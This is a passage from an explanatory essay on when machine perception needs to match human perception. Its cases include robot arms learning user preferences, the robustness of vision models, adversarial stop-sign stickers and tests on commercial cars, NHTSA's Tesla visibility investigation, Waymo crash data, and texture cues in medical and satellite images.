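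These experiments tested vision less than the success rates suggest, because the program that moved the arm received the objects' true positions and did not have to find them in an image. Vision affected only the reward during training. The results show that a robot can learn to judge behaviour from video as a user would, but not that it can find a mug in a knitted cover.

### The cup, the fork and the chips

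The follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a real robot arm and human rankings. The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The arm had learned each task from 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing it, and it often did the task in a way the user disliked.

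The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings, then generated 200 more by itself. The team fine-tuned the robot on those. The table shows how often the user approved of the arm's behaviour in 15 trials.

| Method | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Human rankings alone | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
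| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

RAPL did about as well as using 100 human rankings, with a fifth of the effort. This matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took the team about a day. With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 in success rate is one or two attempts, so the results don't show that RAPL is better than using human rankings for cups and chips.

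The arm used a separate image network to move, and the representation shaped by the user's rankings was again used only to judge behaviour. Since the demonstrations already covered several methods, fine-tuning probably taught the arm which of its existing grasps to choose. It is unclear whether the arm would still find the handle on a cup in a knitted cover.

### When the room changes

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested how robots perform when surfaces, lighting or surrounding objects change. They took 15 vision models that others had trained, kept them fixed, and trained small networks to turn the models' representations into movements by copying demonstrations. The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave, hammering a nail and putting a ring on a peg. Two camera angles and three repetitions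 of each task gave 60 robot controllers per model. They tested each controller in the original scene and ten altered ones, for a total of about 9,000 evaluations in the altered scenes.

Four of the models were designed for robots, and some of these had learned from large collections of videos of people handling objects. All four did well in the original scenes but adapted poorly to new textures or lighting, including those trained on the videos. The best of them ranked seventh of the 15, and one fell from 40% success to 7%.

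Shape bias predicted which ResNets would be most robust, but it predicted almost nothing among vision transformers. A ResNet-50 trained with the DINO method had a strong shape bias, while a comparable transformer trained the same way did not, yet the transformer was much more robust. Burns's team suggest that the structure of transformers may make shape bias unnecessary. They could compare shape bias for only ten of the 15 models, including both ResNets and transformers, so each result depends on just a few models.

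The best predictor for transformers was how well they separated objects from the background. A transformer's last attention step gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others, and the team compared the heavily weighted area with the area an object really covered. They used the *Jaccard index*,

J = area in both / area in either.

If the model marks 100 pixels, the object covers 80 and the two areas share 60, together they cover 120 pixels, so J is 60/120, or 0.5. Nobody had trained the models for this measurement. Models with a higher J succeeded more often in altered scenes, and they also did best when the team put up to nine distracting objects in view.

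This makes sense for the mug, because a robot has to locate the mug's edges to grip it, while shape bias is about how a model labels objects. A model could separate the covered mug from the counter without identifying it. People also separate objects from their backgrounds, so the result supports the value of a human-like ability, though not the one that shape bias measures. The result is still a correlation, because the transformers also differed in their training methods and training images.

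In a small test on a real robot, the team compared a transformer designed for robots with one that separated objects better. A controller using each transformer learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver, then faced new lighting and a new position. The controller using the robot transformer never succeeded and usually failed to locate the screwdriver. The other succeeded in four of ten attempts. It located the screwdriver reliably but often gripped it in the wrong place.

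### Robots that follow written instructions

Newer robots often use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested such models on simulated tasks after changing seven things, including the camera position, lighting, background and wording of the instruction. Performance fell most when the camera angle or the robot's starting position changed. It fell less when the lighting or background changed, so texture was not the models' main weakness.

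Changing the wording of the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, less than expected and the second smallest drop of the seven. The paper's evidence suggests that the models partly ignored the instruction and guessed the task from the scene, so the smaller drop may not be a sign of robustness. A robot that does this might bring the mug when someone asks for the sugar, because people had always asked for the mug on that counter.

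*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models under a wider range of disturbances. They succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal trials and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. On average, they kept only a third of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the view, but 78% when there were distracting objects in the scene. Performance in normal conditions was a poor guide to performance under disturbance. One model succeeded in 95% of normal trials and 50% of disturbed ones, while another managed 94% and 58%.

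The closest test to a knitted cover is changing the surface of the target object. The 19 disturbances in *Colosseum V2* (2026) include changes to the texture and colour of objects, separate from changes to the table and background. Success with a patterned tablecloth or a new background is only weak evidence that a robot can handle the covered mug, because the target still looks as it did in training.

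Some designs resist changes in appearance. *CLAP* (2026) learned partly from videos of people and succeeded in 70% of trials with a patterned tablecloth, different lighting or unfamiliar objects, compared with 57% and 17% for two other models. The paper suggests that the weakest model had learned to reconstruct images, which encouraged it to keep visual details irrelevant to the task.

*RobustVLA* (2025) found that noise, blur and altered lighting often made earlier models misjudge the boundaries of objects, which fits the finding about transformers. It proposes regularisation that penalises a model for choosing a different action when a change to the image doesn't alter its meaning. People decide which changes preserve meaning, as they do in adversarial training.

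The robot in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses its movements mainly from information about the target's identity and location, rather than from the raw image. On the LIBERO-Plus tests, changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered its score by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Moving the objects lowered it by 21.3 points, which the paper attributes to the part that plans movements. The robot could presumably identify a mug and still fail to reach it in an unfamiliar place.

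None of these tests compared models by how closely they resemble people. They show that robots can become less sensitive to surfaces in several ways, and that many of the remaining problems involve viewpoint and movement.

### What the person has not noticed

Some researchers go further and argue that machines must share people's concepts before they can learn what people value. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine a person standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle, when more likely she hasn't noticed the lane.

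The usual way to infer people's goals from their behaviour, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for the preferences R that would best explain a person's actions if she understood her surroundings. Rane's team also infer her own picture of what is possible, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In their main example, Alice can buy coffee at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, which she may think is locked. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer either one, and there is an even chance that she knows the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows concludes that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who allows for ignorance puts the probability of that at 1/1.5, or 67%, because she would certainly go there if she preferred it, but would also go there half the time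 if she preferred the bakery. If Alice then chooses the bakery on a day when she can reach it from the street, the second observer can conclude that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know the building is unlocked.

The team ran both kinds of observer on simple grid mazes with shortcuts that only some simulated walkers noticed. The observers did about equally well in most cases, but they differed when a walker preferred a goal she could reach only by a shortcut she had missed. In three mazes she reached this goal once and settled for the other twice. The standard observer confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the observer that allowed for ignorance inferred the right one.

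Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to interpret the same paths. In the difficult case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. People's answers correlated more strongly with those of the observer that allowed for ignorance (0.97) than with those of the standard observer (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases.

The results show that ignoring a person's beliefs can lead to a bad inference about her values. The experiment doesn't support the word "prerequisite", because the standard method worked when the walker's beliefs were accurate or didn't affect her choice. Alice could also tell the robot that she likes the bakery. The mazes contained one kind of shortcut, and the researchers told the program in advance that people might overlook it. They acknowledge that a real street has countless features a person might miss.

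The successful observer also saw the maze differently from the walker. It knew about the shortcuts and allowed for the possibility that she did not. A robot that saw only what Alice saw would have missed the unlocked building too. In the kitchen, a visitor might drink from a glass because he mistook the covered mug for a hat. The robot should recognise the mug and infer that he may not have, instead of concluding that he prefers glasses.

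### Similar actions, similar values

Judging similarity as people do can also help a machine apply one lesson to new cases. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. The robot should then avoid other actions people consider harmful, without first trying each one.

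Their method predicts the value of new actions by

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the scores of actions the robot has tried, K their similarities to one another and K* their similarities to the new actions. With a single earlier action whose similarity to itself is 1, the prediction is just its score times its similarity to the new one. If stealing candy scored −2 and taking coins from a purse has a similarity of 0.8 to it, the prediction is −1.6. A robot that grouped actions by the objects involved might give the coins a similarity of 0.1 and eating candy one of 0.8. It would learn to avoid eating candy and remain almost indifferent to taking the coins.

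To test this with human judgements, the team collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions and used 20 language models to measure how similar the descriptions were to each other. A learning program used each model's similarities in turn. It tried 25 of the actions and received scores for them, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the higher the program scored and the fewer immoral actions it took, both during learning and afterwards.

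The pattern held for other values, including honesty and fairness. It was weaker for ratings of an action's difficulty, where closer agreement with people made no significant difference on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. In another test, where the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, similarities based on length worked better than human ones. Human-like representations therefore help a program learn human judgements but can be the wrong choice for other targets.

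All the actions were presented as sentences, so the results are not evidence about vision. The ratings also came from English speakers in the United States. The team calls representational alignment helpful but not sufficient for learning values.

### What has to be shared

To follow the woman's request, the robot has to divide the room into the same objects as she does. If it treats the covered mug as a single woolly object, it cannot follow "take the cover off". The robot also has to know that she calls the thing inside a mug, and that she cares about the handle, the coffee staying level and fingers staying out of it. Her words and preferences determine what is correct here, so a robot that disagrees with her about these things is mistaken.

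Other questions, such as how far away the mug is and how hard to grip it, can be answered by measurement. She uses two eyes and her fingertips for this. The robot may instead estimate distance with a laser and adjust its grip using sensors that detect the wool starting to slip. Making it use her methods would gain nothing if its own were more accurate.

The formula of Bobu and colleagues obscures this difference if we apply it to everything the robot represents. Its length penalty applies to every extra number, including a slip reading that the robot needs but the user never thinks about. The formula makes better sense for the part the robot uses to interpret requests and judge results. Even there, the robot can store what the user cares about in a different form, as long as it can recover it.

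The same task can involve both kinds of question. When the robot carries hot coffee past a child, it may measure the gap between its arm and the child by any accurate method, but the people in the room decide how small a gap is too small.

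## Should a self-driving car see the road as a driver does?

Road authorities design roads for human eyes. An American stop sign is a red octagon marked STOP, so a driver can recognise it even when snow covers the word. The law sets out what drivers must do at a stop sign, but it works only if they agree on which objects are stop signs.

If someone sticks a few strips of tape on a stop sign, drivers still see a stop sign, and those on the crossing road still expect approaching cars to stop. A self-driving car that takes it for a speed limit sign is wrong, however well the features it relied on predicted labels in training, because the correct label depends on how people use the sign, as it does for a mug. The distance to a lorry, by contrast, is a physical fact. A driver may misjudge it by many metres, and the car can use any sensor that gives a better figure.

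### Stickers on a stop sign

Most research on fragile features alters the pixels of a stored image, which a vandal at the roadside can't do. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) showed that altering a real sign can also make a classifier mislabel it. The researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern designed to make one particular classifier give a wrong label they had chosen. The classifier gave that label for every laboratory image and for 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

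A classifier only has to name a sign, but a car's software must also find it in a whole street scene. Programs that do both are called detectors. The title of an early reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), states its finding. Later attacks did fool some detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, in real driving conditions, but a result from one system is weak evidence about others.

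*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in February 2025, reports the broadest test of commercial cars. It covered four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, giving five pairs of car and sign. The team rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, made two versions of each, and drove every car past every relevant sign three times.

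The cars recognised all the unaltered signs. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, the alteration never hid the sign from the car. In the other two, which both involved the same car's stop-sign function, it hid the sign on all three runs. The alterations' average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers, which had also tested altered signs on systems the signs were not designed for.

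That average is little comfort to the owner of the vulnerable car. The 28 failures also don't show that the other cars are safe, because the team tested on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park, and tried only to hide signs, not to make a car mistake one sign for another. The experiment does show that an attack's success against a laboratory model is a poor guide to how a given car will respond to it.

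### Keeping a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the gap. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Once their software detected a sign, it kept the sign's type and position in memory until the car had passed.

Suppose an altered sign escapes detection with probability f each time the software checks, and the software checks n times on the way to the junction. If the checks are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability

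fⁿ.

With f = 0.9 and n = 20, this is only 12%, though the success rate averaged over frames in a laboratory test would still be 90%. Repeated checks make a false sign more likely to succeed. If the software accepts the sign with probability 0.1 at each check, the probability that it does so at least once in 20 checks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and it then keeps the sign in memory. Successive frames look much alike, so the checks are not independent and both effects are weaker in practice. But Wang's team calculate that some published hiding methods with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a system with this kind of memory.

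Memory does not explain the study's own road results very well. The car without memory resisted every altered stop sign, and the function that failed was in a car with memory. Carmakers keep their software secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the resistant cars used features closer to a driver's or just different from those the laboratory models used.

Ordinary faults in signs and markings are more common than sabotage. *Automated Vehicles and Infrastructure Enablers* (2022), a report from the engineering body SAE, notes that irregular signs and markings confuse both human and machine drivers. A car that saw exactly as people do would be confused by them too, and the remedy is to repair the signs and markings.

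A car can also recognise a sign and fail to obey it. In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as the petitioner's evidence and reports no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars may have misread the signs, misjudged whether the limit was in force, or read everything correctly and still driven too fast.

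### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records the direction and colour of light but not how far the light has travelled, so software has to infer distance. One clue is apparent size. An object of width W that spans an angle θ, in radians, is about W/θ away. A lorry 2.5 metres wide that spans 0.025 radians is 100 metres away, but software that took it for a van 2 metres wide would calculate 80. (Movement and the difference between two camera views give further clues that don't depend on recognising the lorry.)

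*Lidar* sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. If a pulse returns after t seconds and c is the speed of light, the object is ct/2 away. An echo after 667 nanoseconds therefore comes from 100 metres away, whether the object is a lorry, a van or a fallen tree. *Radar* uses radio waves, and can also use the change in their frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching.

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and its driving software now relies on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the decision in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets," he wrote, concluding that cameras and artificial networks are the only way to a general solution. He added that vision had become so good that radar was reducing the signal-to-noise ratio.

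Human drivers show that light carries enough information to drive as well as people do, at least when a human brain interprets it. Cameras are also necessary on roads designed for human sight, because radar cannot tell a red light from a green one. But neither point means that a car must rely on cameras alone. Matching human performance is also not good enough in fog or low sun, when people crash too.

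The argument about noise is better than it may seem. Suppose the camera's estimate of a distance has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 metre and the radar's 5 metres, and the errors are unrelated. A program that simply averaged the two would have an error of √(1² + 5²)/2, or about 2.5 metres, so adding radar would make it worse. If the program weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, the combined error is

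1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

or 0.98 metres, which is slightly better than the camera alone.

If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres, the combined error is 4.9 metres with the right weights, but about 19 with the weights for clear weather. Radar is therefore most valuable when the camera fails, provided the software detects the failure. The weighting accounts only for small random errors, and radar can also make other kinds. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that radar can pick up reflections and misinterpret objects, which might make a car brake for no reason.

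Jalopnik questions why a carmaker would refuse a sensor that outperforms human sight, and claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is truer of radar, because fog also scatters lidar's laser light. Carmakers still have reason to add such sensors, because low sun that blinds one camera is likely to blind a second one facing the same way but unlikely to affect radar.

### The investigation of camera-only driving

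Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, performs in poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It includes software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, from October 2026, reports that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The case is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that NHTSA is checking whether six more are related.

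According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras in the crashes the agency reviewed, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes revealed in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

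The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when its vision is degraded and to warn the driver in time. NHTSA has not found that leaving out radar is a defect, and better warnings might satisfy the agency without any new sensor. But a warning leaves the driving to a person who may be looking into the same glare and may have stopped paying attention.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document is not public, and Playtech cautions that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow case. Other requests could produce better evidence. NHTSA wants the distances at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and any tests from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone.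 It also wants the reasons for a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

A car can also make the opposite error and brake for things that are not there. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected slowing, citing little demonstrated hazard. Software that requires stronger evidence before braking will brake less often without cause but will also miss more real obstacles. NHTSA has asked Tesla what such trade-offs it observed when it tried to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

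The engineering analysis was still open in October 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes, and a crash with the system on is not in itself evidence that the cameras failed.

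### What Waymo's record can and can't settle

The best safety figures for driverless cars come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

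Waymo has to report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

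Waymo's own analysis is larger, covering 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that difference comes to the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the human figure includes a 32% correction for injuries that drivers don't report, and Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

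Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object to comparing new, expensively equipped cars with all human traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that summary figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures and minor incidents seem less important.

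The data are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. They are much weaker evidence that lidar and radar make cars safer, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its software and in where its cars drive. As of late 2026, no figures separate the effect of the sensors from these other differences. A fair comparison would need crash rates for a camera-only fleet driving on similar streets without a supervising driver, but other companies don't have to publish the mileage needed to calculate them.

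### Signs with a second message

Road authorities could also change the signs. The manufacturer 3M has developed sign coverings that carry a code for machines. Traffic Technology Today describes a demonstration by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute in which the signs looked and worked as usual for drivers but contained a code they could not see. 3M says such a code can hold information that the visible sign does not show. The South China Morning Post reported in 2017 that hidden messages could help cars work out where they are.

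With a code, the car does not have to infer a sign's meaning from features that happened to predict it in training. Engineers choose the pattern and publish what it means, so it is a machine-optimal feature by design. Butcher (2021) describes another approach, which marks the surface itself with transparent reflective tape. The tape produces rainbow patterns in white light and concentric rings under an infrared laser. A car with lidar could look for the rings on a stop sign even if someone had damaged or altered the sign's face.

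A car that reads both a sign and its code can check one against the other. Suppose the camera misreads one sign in 100, one code in 100 is out of date, and the two errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong at only one sign in 10,000, but exactly one will be wrong at about one sign in 50. A car that passes 200 signs a day would then find about four conflicts a day, so it needs a rule for handling them.

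When a sign's visible face and its code disagree, the car should follow the face. If a road crew replaces a 50 with a 30 and forgets to update the code, the drivers around the car will slow to 30, and pedestrians will expect them to. People also notice missing or defaced signs and can report them, while a faulty code can go unnoticed for months. A digital signature could prove that the road authority had issued the code, but not that the code was current or that nobody had moved it to another pole.

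Obeying the stricter instruction works when a sign's face and its code give modestly different speed limits, but a false "stop" code on a motorway could make the car brake hard in front of drivers who see no reason for it. A safer rule would have the car respond to the code by checking the sign again, slowing gently and reporting the mismatch to the road authority. If the camera cannot read the sign at all, perhaps because of snow, the code is useful evidence of what the face shows.

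The rule is different for information about the car's position. If a code places the car 40 metres before a junction and the map places it 60 metres before, a measurement can show which is wrong, whatever drivers believe. 3M itself warns that separate infrastructure for people and machines would be costly, and recommends markings that serve both, such as high-contrast lane lines. Shared markings also avoid most conflicts, because cars and drivers respond to the same paint.

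### Driving among people who can't see as far

A car needs human-aligned perception for anything people use to direct one another, such as signs, traffic lights, indicators and a police officer's raised hand. This includes lane lines, which are sometimes ambiguous. Where roadworks leave old and new lines overlapping, the car has to identify the lane that drivers are actually following.

A car can measure distance, speed and ice on the road with lasers, radio waves or the slip of its tyres, and it does not need to perceive them as a driver does.

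Even with perfect measurements, the car has to allow for what other people can perceive. Suppose radar lets it detect a lorry 150 metres ahead in fog and stop safely from 90 km/h. A pedestrian at the kerb, who can see only 30 metres, looks both ways and steps out. At that speed the car covers 30 metres in 1.2 seconds. The car should therefore slow down in fog, even though its sensors can measure through it.

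## When may a machine use textures that people ignore?

A self-driving car has to recognise the same stop signs as the drivers around it. A model that classifies satellite images of wheat fields or microscope images of tumours doesn't have to use the same cues as people, and shape may be a poor guide to the label in such images. Burgert and colleagues compared the cues that networks depend on in everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, using five datasets of each kind.

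They trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset, then altered the test images as they had for people, by shuffling tiles, smoothing surfaces or removing colour. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so it would have been misleading simply to divide the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on the originals. With two classes, a model that fell from 95% to 50% would seem to have kept 53% of its accuracy, although it was only guessing. The team therefore used

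rescaled accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance),

where A_chance is 1/C for C classes. The guessing model now scores 0. With 20 classes, chance is 5%, so the same fall from 95% to 50% gives 45/90, or 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling the tiles did by far the most harm. Most of the medical models lost a lot of accuracy without colour, but the one for chest X-rays did not, because X-rays have no colour. Smoothing, which removes texture, moderately harmed the models for tissue and blood cells but hardly affected those for retinas and skin lesions. All five satellite models lost a lot of accuracy with smoothing. They also depended on colour, and shuffling harmed them less than the models for everyday photographs.

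Some of the medical models were weak. The retinal network classified only 57.5% of its original images correctly, so it is a poor guide to the features an accurate network would use. The smoothing filter may also remove more detail from a satellite image, where a row of trees can be a few pixels wide, than from a photograph of a dog. Still, the difference between satellite images and photographs appeared in every satellite dataset.

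### Fields and tissue

In satellite images, the row spacing, grain and colour of a crop identify a wheat field better than its outline does. An outline helps to identify a mug, but a field's outline follows property boundaries, so a neighbouring pasture can have the same one. Satellite datasets are also made up of small rectangular images, and an image taken wholly inside a field or forest shows no outline.

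In tissue samples, too, the edges of the picture don't depend on the disease. A technician cuts a thin slice, stains it with dye and photographs small areas of it, so the knife and the camera determine the edges. The evidence of disease is in the size and crowding of the cells and in how much dye they absorb. Each cell has an outline, but thousands of cells side by side make a texture.

Experts who read medical and satellite images use many of the same cues as models. A pathologist looks at the stain and at how crowded the cells are, so a model that uses those cues is human-like in this task. Burgert's team tested no people on medical or satellite images, so their results don't show how far experts and models differ there. Even on everyday photographs, their network relied unusually little on local shape to recognize corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras.

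The images a network learns from first also affect the cues it uses. When the team started with a network already trained on everyday photographs, the satellite models became less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, in some cases by 20%, and slightly more sensitive to disrupted shape. A designer who starts this way, as many do, may end up with a model that relies more on shape in a task where shape is of little use.

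### Skin lesions

Shape matters more for skin lesions, but it is not enough. Doctors looking for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, often follow the ABCD rule (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). They also use a magnifier to look for fine patterns of pigment. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues examined shape bias in this task in 2022. According to a summary by Burgert and colleagues, they argued that the cues in medical images are entangled and that pushing a model towards shape may be counterproductive. For example, the irregularity of a border depends partly on how the pigment fades at the edge. A model that ignored fine pigment patterns could lose evidence that doctors use.

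But a model free to use any feature may rely on a bad one. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), researchers erased the colours inside each lesion, then concealed its border and finally its size. A network trained on what remained still classified the images much better than chance. The researchers suspect that it used traces of how clinics had collected the images. If so, a network trained on whole images could use them too, though the experiment doesn't show that it does. A designer who drops the constraint on shape therefore needs some other way to keep the model from using such traces.

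### Sex and heart risk in the retina

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contain information that doctors had not been using. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to infer facts about patients from these photographs. According to the review *Retinal Imaging as a Window into Cardiovascular Health*, they trained it on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients.

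The network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 (guessing would give 0.5), although doctors do not normally tell a patient's sex from the retina. Its average error was 3.26 years for age and 11.23 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings. Its AUC was 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for major cardiac events.

The team also mapped the regions that most affected the network's answers. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* describes strong responses along the blood vessels for age and smoking. For sex, the network also responded to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The maps show where the evidence is, but not whether it is a vessel's width, colour or branching.

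*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, a later experiment with other patients, again reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex. Its network explained 89% of the variation in age, while Poplin's explained 74% and 82% in two groups. The later figure is higher partly because the network combined several photographs of each person. The signs of age and sex are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one collection of photographs.

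The same experiment weakens the claim about heart disease, because the network's estimates of other risk factors came partly through age and sex. Suppose blood pressure varies with a standard deviation of 18 mmHg and has a correlation of 0.5 with age. Someone who knows only a patient's age can predict the pressure with a typical error of

18 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 15.6 mmHg.

A network that could estimate only age from a retinal photograph would thus seem to detect blood pressure a little. The researchers did find further information in the images about blood pressure, blood sugar and body fat. But a clinic already knows its patients' ages and can measure their blood pressure with a cuff. A photograph helps predict heart attacks only if it improves on a prediction from age and blood pressure.

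### Leaking welds and generated pictures

In a factory, an independent check can be quick. Suppose a camera inspects welds on battery cases, and a model learns that a slight change in the metal's sheen predicts a leak. Inspectors can't see the change, but they can fill a case with gas and test whether any escapes.

Even if the gas test confirms the model's predictions, the link between the sheen and leaks might be an accident of the dataset. If most of the leaking cases in the training images came from one night shift with a new lamp, the model may have learned to recognise the lamp. The factory can check this by photographing the same cases under the old lamp and the new one.

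Rare faults also make a model's misses hard to count. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases leak, and the model flags 95% of the leaking cases and 1% of the sound ones. It flags 95 cases that leak and 999 that do not. The gas test soon clears the sound ones. The five leaking cases it misses are among the 98,906 that passed, so inspectors who tested those at random would find about one leak in every 20,000 tests. If they tested only the flagged cases, they would never learn how many leaks the model misses.

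A generated picture is made differently from a photograph, but the difference may not be visible. Some image generators produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it. Suppose a program doubles a row of pixels by inserting the average of each neighbouring pair, so that 100, 104, 96 becomes 100, 102, 104, 100, 96. Subtracting from each inner pixel the average of its two neighbours gives 0, 3 and 0. Along a whole row, the zeros appear at every second pixel. No one would see this pattern in the picture, but a detector could find it easily. Real generators enlarge images in more complicated ways, and cameras leave regular traces of their own when they fill in missing colours, so a real detector has to learn subtler differences.

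Whether a picture is generated does not depend on how it looks to people, so a detector may reasonably use a trace that the generator leaves and people ignore. But resizing or compressing the picture can erase the trace, a new generator may never produce it, and a forger who knows about it can remove it. The detector therefore needs new tests whenever the generators change, and the absence of a trace is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

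### Race in X-rays

The hardest case is a real pattern found at many hospitals. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The team treats race as a social category rather than a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

The networks identified race from chest X-rays in three collections with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. When the team trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98. Networks also identified race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), hand X-rays (0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

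Gichoya's team tested ordinary explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diseases gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, left the AUC at about 0.95. One ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole.

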